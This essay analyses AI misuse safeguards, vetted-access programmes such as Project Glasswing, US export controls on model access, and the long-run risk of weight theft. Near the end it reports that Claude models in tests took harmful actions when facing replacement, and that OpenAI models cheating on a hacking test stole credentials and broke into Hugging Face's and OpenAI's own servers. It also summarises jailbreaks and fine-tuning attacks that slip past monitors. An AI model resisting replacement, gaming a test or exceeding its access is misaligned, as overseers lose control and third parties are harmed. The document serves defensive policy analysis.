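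Safeguards that work in conversation may also work less well when a model operates a computer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to misuse in some computer-use settings. In some tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help with developing chemical weapons (Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026)).

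Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But they may not find out quickly, because researchers who discover one lack a safe and reliable way to report it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

### Limits on protecting fine-tuning

Redwood Research expected fine-tuning to complicate its plan, because a customer could give the model knowledge that the monitors lack. It suggested that developers might allow only large corporate customers to fine-tune powerful models.

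Better monitors would not fully solve the problem if they judge each training example and each answer separately. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues built attacks in which every training example and every answer was harmless on its own, but the answers together conveyed dangerous information. The attacks worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning API and got past a stronger monitoring system the researchers had designed, which caught other fine-tuning attacks.

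The researchers used multiple-choice questions, so they did not show that a customer could get long practical instructions this way. Still, a developer that offers fine-tuning cannot rely on checking one example at a time, however accurate the checks are. It has to look for patterns across everything a customer uploads and receives, or restrict who may fine-tune.

### Misuse that Anthropic has found

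Real cases of misuse show what happens outside tests. They include only the misuse that developers detect, so nobody can work out from them what share goes unnoticed.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to carry out intrusions autonomously. By September 2026, it had seen the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude around the clock to search for unknown software flaws.

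Anthropic usually bans the accounts involved. After an earlier extortion campaign, it also built an automated screening tool and a faster way to detect similar cases (Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*).

Stolen API keys make bans less effective because the requests appear to come from an honest customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only other people's keys. Associates of the ShinyHunters crime group used one victim's key for about three weeks. In these cases, checking the customer's passport would have identified the key's owner rather than the attacker.

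A ban may also come too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and the group spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. It had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that do not depend on Claude. The group could keep using these tools even if Anthropic ended its access to the model.

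All of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. That fits FAR.AI's results for Fable, although attackers may have chosen models that were easier to use.

Anthropic also described five biological cases but did not name the institutions or countries, or claim that the scientists meant harm. The first began in May 2026 with a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A classifier blocked every exchange about it, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

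A platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service that kept no record of their conversations, which made later review much harder. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days, then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results, which described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms.

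In the second case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help.

The filters did not stop the other three. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to catalogue and redesign toxins, and met little resistance. Anthropic eventually banned them because they were using Claude from unsupported regions.

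Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and they did that well. They did much less about skilled scientists whose work could lead to either a medicine or a weapon. An expert reviewer would face the same difficulty, because they can't tell from the requests what the scientist intends to do with the answers. This weakens Redwood Research's calculation more than a low catch rate does, because 100 such questions don't necessarily give the developer 100 chances to recognise a weapons project.

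Anthropic searched 30 days of platform activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have dangerous uses. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological help only to trusted users. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, made a similar recommendation in The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

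### What a developer would have to show

A developer that relies on safeguards can make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is unable to give dangerous help, or that its safeguards keep people from getting that help. If the model is highly capable, the developer can only make the argument about safeguards.

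Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Their case covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to support three claims:

1. The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures, this risk stays below a set limit.
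3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the developer offers the model.

Most of the work is in supporting the claim about the limit. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. The developer then pays skilled testers to get useful answers to these requests and records how long each tester takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results. The developer can then estimate how much effort a novice would need to get any given number of answers.

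The next step is to convert effort into risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as:

**a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success for someone who keeps trying for a time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. (The printed formula for the world without the model uses the success curve for a model with no safeguards, which appears to be a mistake.)

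Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer. As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year try to build a weapon, and each needs 60 answers at two per day. Those who get all 60 have a 10% chance of success, and the rest have none. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days, and four of the ten persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. If getting past the safeguards adds a day per answer, the project takes 90 days. If only one novice in 20 persists that long, the expected number falls to 0.05. A universal jailbreak that anyone could use would remove the extra 60 days, and the expected number would rise back towards 0.4.

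Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, with testers free to look for jailbreaks wherever real users might find them. Their hypothetical developer has one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In their simulation, the risk takes about three months to cross the limit after the safeguards fail completely, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. A month would be far too long if a jailbroken model could help someone cause a disaster within days. Clymer and colleagues don't solve this problem, and they say their argument is also hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm. They call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

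By late 2026, the developers with the best safeguards could make a fairly good case of this kind about novices and known biological weapons. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, which can take only hours. It does not cover skilled researchers at state institutions, the group Anthropic found using Claude for the most worrying biology.

Weight security supports the claim that a model's safeguards will stay in place. As evidence for this claim, Clymer and colleagues suggest that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This is reasonable to assume of novices, but not of a state that might steal the weights. Strong weight security lets a developer rule out such a theft more confidently, but the developer still has to show by other means that it has identified the important routes to harm and that its customers cannot get past the safeguards faster than it can respond.

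## Limiting access to vetted customers

Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that it should give the most advanced biological help only to trusted users. A developer can apply the same idea to a whole model by serving only organisations it has vetted. The argument that secure weights justify external access looks stronger when "external access" means a few dozen or a few hundred known customers instead of anyone with a payment card.

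### What vetting changes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers for security professionals who need looser filters. Some of these professionals write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, to test whether the flaw is dangerous.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users per organisation | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
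| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Photo ID, or business verification |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Evidence of past testing work, background checks on staff, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | Much the same, plus a review with the US government |

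Checks like these make a ban more effective, because a penetration testing firm with a registered name, certified staff and a public record can't easily come back under another name.

Vetting also gives the developer a contract to enforce. By default, customers may use the programme only on their own systems, and a firm that serves clients without separate approval can lose its access. Vetting should improve monitoring too, because a reviewer who knows that a customer tests banking software can see that a question about power stations is out of place. However, Anthropic lets some customers with an existing exemption keep no record of their conversations, so a later review would lack evidence it needs.

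Customers who pass these checks get a more dangerous product. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed about 38 times as many exploit tasks under the settings for vetted defenders as under its standard safeguards. As a crude illustration, assume the harm each malicious user can do rises in the same proportion. Vetting that keeps out 19 of every 20 malicious users would then nearly double the expected harm, because it reduces their number only 20-fold. The real increase in harm per user is probably smaller, since determined attackers would try to jailbreak the public version. But a developer that loosens its filters for vetted customers needs very good vetting.

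### The people behind each account

A vetted customer has employees, contractors and suppliers, most of whom the developer never meets. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a few dozen companies. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought thousands of people across those companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

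Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. An organisation with 25 users then has a 2.5% chance per year of an outsider getting in. Across 200 such organisations, with 5,000 users in total, the chance is over 99%. Anthropic's limits on users apply to each organisation separately, so they do not stop the total from growing as more organisations join.

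Customers can also be hacked, and the programme's technical rules may matter more here than its identity checks. The Defense Access tier now requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days. Associates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for three weeks, which this rule would have cut to one. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. However, applicants mostly attest to their own security controls, and they may wrongly believe those controls work.

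### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

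Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

A few people in a private online forum reportedly got access the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documentation and one person who feared reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), that person said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

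The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a group using the chat service Discord guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that environment. Its August risk report later confirmed what appears to be the same incident, the breach in which contractors obtained an API key but nobody reached the weights. The claim that the group meant no harm still rests on Bloomberg's source.

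The case bears on the premise that a developer holding the only copies of the weights can keep misuse acceptably low. It is not evidence against the premise that strong security makes theft unlikely, since nobody took the weights. Anthropic was relying heavily on its choice of users because it did not yet have filters good enough for a general release. When people it had not chosen gained access, little besides their own good intentions kept them from misusing the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic also seems to have taken about two weeks to discover that they had access.

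The premise partly holds. Keeping control of the weights did not stop unauthorized people from using the model, but it let Anthropic cut off their access soon after learning of the breach. Anthropic could not have done this if those people had stolen a copy of the weights.

Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in through a system reserved for Anthropic's own vendors, some of whom help with model development. This could have happened without any Glasswing partner doing anything wrong. A developer that kept its model in-house but used the same contractors might have had the same breach, so much of this risk does not come from granting external access. However, Glasswing's partners also bring in their own contractors, and the risk of a breach through them would not exist without external access.

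Lindner drew the much stronger conclusion that China must already have reached the model, though nothing published about the incident shows this. Still, if hobbyists could get in partly by guessing an address, a developer should not assume that an intelligence agency would find it difficult.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that releasing such a model to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

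One week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5 to everyone. The earlier statement may just have been cautious, but an outsider would struggle to tell from the two statements what had changed.

The Fable and Mythos tiers share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Glasswing partners. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. Vetting of this kind can match access quite precisely to a customer's work, since a hospital's security team, for example, does not need help with biological viruses.

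Anthropic has kept the two tiers since then. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* again describes one model with two levels of safeguards, and version 5.2, released in November, has the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists two routes to the restricted version: the cyber programme described above and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers.

When vetting keeps the number of customers small, a model sends out little data, so its developer can tightly limit outgoing traffic and slow any theft. Once the same model is also sold to the public as Fable, a thief can target the busier servers, and restricting Mythos no longer does much to protect the weights. Even Mythos Preview, which had no public version, was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own API.

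OpenAI runs a comparable system for cybersecurity. Machine Herald (2026) reports that on 7 May the company began giving vetted security teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse security work less often. This is the top tier of OpenAI's three-tier Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Shortly before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's approach to Mythos as "fear-based marketing". For biology, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company rely on users being trustworthy.

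### The US restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

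The government then eased the restrictions in stages. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic suspends both models | |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations, for Mythos 5 only | OpenAI opens a preview to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | |
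| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | |
| 9 July | | Planned date of the wider release, after White House clearance |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the order's two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern itself.

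The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, weaker ones such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

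If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. According to S&P Global, Kessler, a Commerce official who oversees export controls, said the government based the order on its own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. It had a short list of known users that officials could approve, whereas Fable was open to the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce assessed the "diversion risks" before exempting the organisations on its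 list.

The US government requested limits on GPT-5.6 rather than ordering them. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Two White House offices made the request while they worked on a way to test new models. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies in the preview. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the government had cleared a general release by 8 July.

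In both episodes, the developers had kept the models' weights. Reddie, a public policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a change in what crosses the border in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The weights stay in the United States, and only access to the model's abilities goes abroad. The order treated that access as a transfer that needs a licence, like a shipment of controlled technology. On this view, a developer that has perfectly secured its weights may still be handing over something the government wants to control.

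The legal basis for that view is doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

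Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for the government, which is that giving foreign companies a model's answers may amount to giving them the model if they can rebuild its abilities from those answers through distillation. The essay counters that, for ordinary software, the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a release of its source code, even though people can sometimes work backwards from the program to the code.

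That is a good legal argument, but it does less to settle the policy question. Alibaba's distillation campaign was a large-scale attempt to copy abilities, and a government can reasonably worry about that however its export rules classify it. But a ban on all foreign users is a blunt remedy. Restricting the model to vetted customers also seems to work against distillation, since Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos, and it lets foreign defenders keep their access.

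### Who gets in, and who chooses

A developer that chooses its customers also decides which organisations gain an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Several of the launch partners are among the world's richest companies, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Claude through their cloud platforms.

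Anthropic's best reply is that these companies' software is widely used. For most of the partners added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When a browser maker repairs its browser, everyone who uses it benefits, whether or not they were on the list. The reply is less convincing for a hospital or a water company whose weaknesses lie in its own old equipment and settings, because no browser maker will find those.

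Smaller defenders therefore have a fair complaint, and Lindner expected them to have the most trouble keeping up with attackers who use AI. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it was serving about 200 at the time. In June, the export order cut off defenders abroad along with everyone else.

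One remedy is to give people the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a suggested repair or an alert. Because users can't prompt the model directly, they can't easily use it to build an attack. Anthropic's own product scans a customer's code with Mythos 5, and a person has to approve each repair.

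This is probably the most promising way to help defenders who fail the stricter checks. It still leaves some risk, because an attacker could use a list of flaws against other people who run the same code. The product is for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well the developer enforces that condition.

Another remedy is to admit more people. Defense Access is open to individuals with a photo ID and a paid account, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. This is much fairer than a list of 50 organisations, but it loses much of the list's safety advantage, because a vetted programme with enough members becomes a public API with an identity check. Anthropic partly compensates by reserving exploit writing for the higher tiers. A developer that cites vetting as a reason for access has to specify which tier it means, because we can infer little about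 thousands of individual subscribers from evidence about 25 named specialists at a bank.

People also disagree about who should make these choices. Reddie observes that controlling use instead of weights turns companies into gatekeepers, even though their commercial interests may not match the public's. Companies do, however, have technical knowledge that governments often lack. Government approval also has problems. In the GPT-5.6 preview, officials approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the criteria were unclear.

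Anthropic objected to the June order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted this done through a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. In April it had suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run work like Project Glasswing. For now, Anthropic makes most decisions itself and reviews applications for its top tier with the US government. A foreign company that wants to test its own country's power grid with the least restricted version would therefore need a review involving the US government.

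## Theft after access has been granted

Decisions about access can be reversed, but a theft of the weights cannot. Anthropic cut off the people who had got into Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department closed two models to foreigners and reopened them within three weeks. A developer must also keep preventing theft long after it has closed the API. Two premises of the argument for access depend on these facts: that a copy outside the developer's control is the gravest danger, and that protection lasts as long as the model is dangerous.

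### What a thief has that a customer lacks

A developer that serves a model can correct the model's flaws after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Someone who stole a model's weights would likewise be free of the developer's monitoring, bans and corrections.

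The only safeguards a thief faces are the refusals trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to remove safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can hope to do is make removing them laborious.

In 2026 tests, the safeguards on open-weight models offered little resistance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two models through simulated hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past those refusals. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi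 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated network. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Because these models had weak safeguards, the tests are poor evidence of how long a thief would need to strip strong ones.

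If a developer leaves a dangerous subject out of the training data, the model never learns it, and this protection would remain if the weights were stolen. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which this approach greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A company that sells advanced biological help to vetted researchers must also keep at least one set of weights that contains the biological knowledge.

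A thief also faces practical limits. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee also assumes that the only buyers for a stolen copy would be countries racing to build the most advanced AI. If so, the most likely thieves are those who want to use the model themselves, and running costs are a small obstacle for them. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's prices, and AISI estimated that the same attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

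The more work a harmful use takes, the worse theft is compared with a jailbreak. A customer who jailbreaks a highly capable model gets nearly its full ability, but only until the developer notices. If a few good answers are enough to cause the harm, a jailbreak is almost as bad as a theft. Theft is much worse for uses that take months of computing, such as automating AI research or attacking many networks at once, because a thief can do all of that work unobserved. The premise that an uncontrolled copy is the most serious danger therefore holds best for those uses.

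### Closing the API does not end the risk

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that companies test and secure their models too late. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it off the API, and stop staff from misusing it by ending internal use. But the weights still exist, and someone may steal them even if the company never trains another model. METR therefore calls training much less reversible than release, and wants developers to secure their weights before they build anything more powerful.

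A low yearly risk adds up over the time a developer keeps the weights. If the chance of theft is *p* each year, the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the chance that a model's weights are stolen is 2% a year, the cumulative chance over ten years is 18%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and doubles every year because attackers improve faster than defenders, the cumulative chance reaches 28% in five years, and almost half of that comes from the fifth year. These rates are invented, because nobody has published a reliable estimate for a real company. A developer can lower the cumulative chance by keeping the weights for less time or by stopping the yearly chance from growing.

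In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every released model for at least as long as the company exists. It released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, but paying users can still talk to it and developers can request it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi also wants Anthropic to arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes, until it is safe to publish them.

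Anthropic's reasons for the promise show what would be lost by deleting weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that preserving weights will make retirement less threatening to them. It adds, most speculatively, that models might have interests of their own. Weights are also expensive to produce; AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of the largest training runs at close to $1 billion. If someone had already stolen a copy, deletion would also destroy the developer's best means of finding out what the thief could do with it.

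Anthropic describes its promise to preserve retired models as small and low-cost. That is true of storage, but it leaves out the cost of guarding a dangerous model for decades. Anthropic can reduce that cost without deleting the model. RAND's strictest measures require complete isolation except for copies that serve customers, and a retired model has no customers, so a developer could move one copy of a highly capable model onto an isolated network or a disk in a vault and delete the rest. Keeping the model available on request, as Anthropic does with Opus 3, would give up most of this advantage. That seems harmless for a model from 2024, but much less so for Mythos 5.2.

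The promise also covers any model that Anthropic uses significantly in-house, even if it never sells access. Selling access to such a model does not lengthen the period in which someone could steal it.

### Whether AI helps thieves or guards more

The yearly chance of theft is unlikely to stay constant, because attackers and defenders both now use AI, and recent work on the Firefox browser shows gains for each. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Developers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model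 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Defenders keep their advantage only if they install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws those patches fix. This is easier for an AI company than for a browser maker, because the AI company can update its own servers without waiting for millions of users to install a patch. It still depends on its suppliers to produce the patches.

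The July break-in at Hugging Face also provides evidence for both sides. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models looked for secret information that would help them cheat. According to OpenAI, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after OpenAI's models had run code on 41 production servers.

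OpenAI's defences also failed. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents penetrated OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords, keys and similar credentials. A thief trying to reach the weights would want these. Because the agents started inside OpenAI, the incident is better evidence about AI as an insider than about outside thieves.

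It is unclear whether attackers or defenders are gaining faster. A yearly doubling of the risk is only one possibility, but a developer cannot assume that this year's defences will be adequate for the next five years. The uncertainty matters most for models that are still connected to customers, because a copy on an isolated network is much less exposed to an attacker's software.

### How much of a later theft is owed to access

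Given METR's point, a company cannot cite its ability to close the API as protection against theft. Most of the theft risk may come from having the model at all, so critics cannot attribute all of it to access. The formula for added risk counts only the difference that access makes, which could arise in several ways.

External access requires more copies of the model to serve customers. A company with customers around the world runs these copies in many places, often on other companies' clouds. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, argues that a more complex system offers attackers more ways in. The company can wipe the copies when it stops selling the model, so this part of the added risk is mostly temporary.

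Granting access also involves more people, both staff and partners. The two best-known leaks of weights began with people who had received them legitimately. In early 2023, Meta let approved researchers, officials and members of civil society apply for its LLaMA models. Within weeks, a 4chan user had posted a link from which anyone could download two of them (Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, 2023). In early 2024, a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released it (The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*). Mistral had watermarked the copy, but that did not prevent the leak.

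In both cases, the outsiders already had the model weights, which API customers do not have. The leaks are therefore a reason against giving partners copies to run, but only weak evidence about selling API access.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public since then. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) uses "theft" to mean distillation rather than the copying of weights, and the other event it records is Anthropic's accidental release of 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. AI Frontiers lists similar lapses that exposed something other than weights. An intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence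 about well-resourced states, which rarely get caught in public.

Finally, selling access shows that a model is worth stealing. METR notes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security. Once customers and testers have published their results, closing the API cannot restore that secrecy. This effect is probably modest for the largest companies, which announce impressive models before releasing them, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a model that performed at gold-medal level in a mathematics competition. Access may also remove one motive for theft. Banerjee thinks a thief could profit from selling a stolen model's answers only if the public could not already buy them.

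A calculation shows which of these effects matters most. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a year for a model in-house or in storage, and 2% a year while it serves customers, which it does for two years out of ten. (Again, the rates are invented.)

| | Chance of theft over ten years | Owed to access |
|---|---|---|
| Never served, 1% a year | 9.6% | None |
| Served for two years at 2%, then 1% a year | 11.4% | 1.8 points |
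| Served for two years at 2%, then 1.5% a year | 14.9% | 5.3 points |

If closing the API returns the risk to its old level, access accounts for less than a sixth of the total risk. If access leaves a small lasting increase, because the model is now famous or former staff know how it is guarded, that increase adds more risk than the two years of service. A developer that wants to keep the added risk low therefore needs to pay most attention to the risk that remains after the API closes.

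### How soon a stolen model stops mattering

These figures count thefts in the first and tenth years as equally bad, but the later theft would be less bad if anyone could already download an equally capable model. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights were released. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison on its own index, and CAISI matches models tested on its own set of tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest recent estimate.

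| Open-weight model | Abilities compared | How far behind | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
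| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

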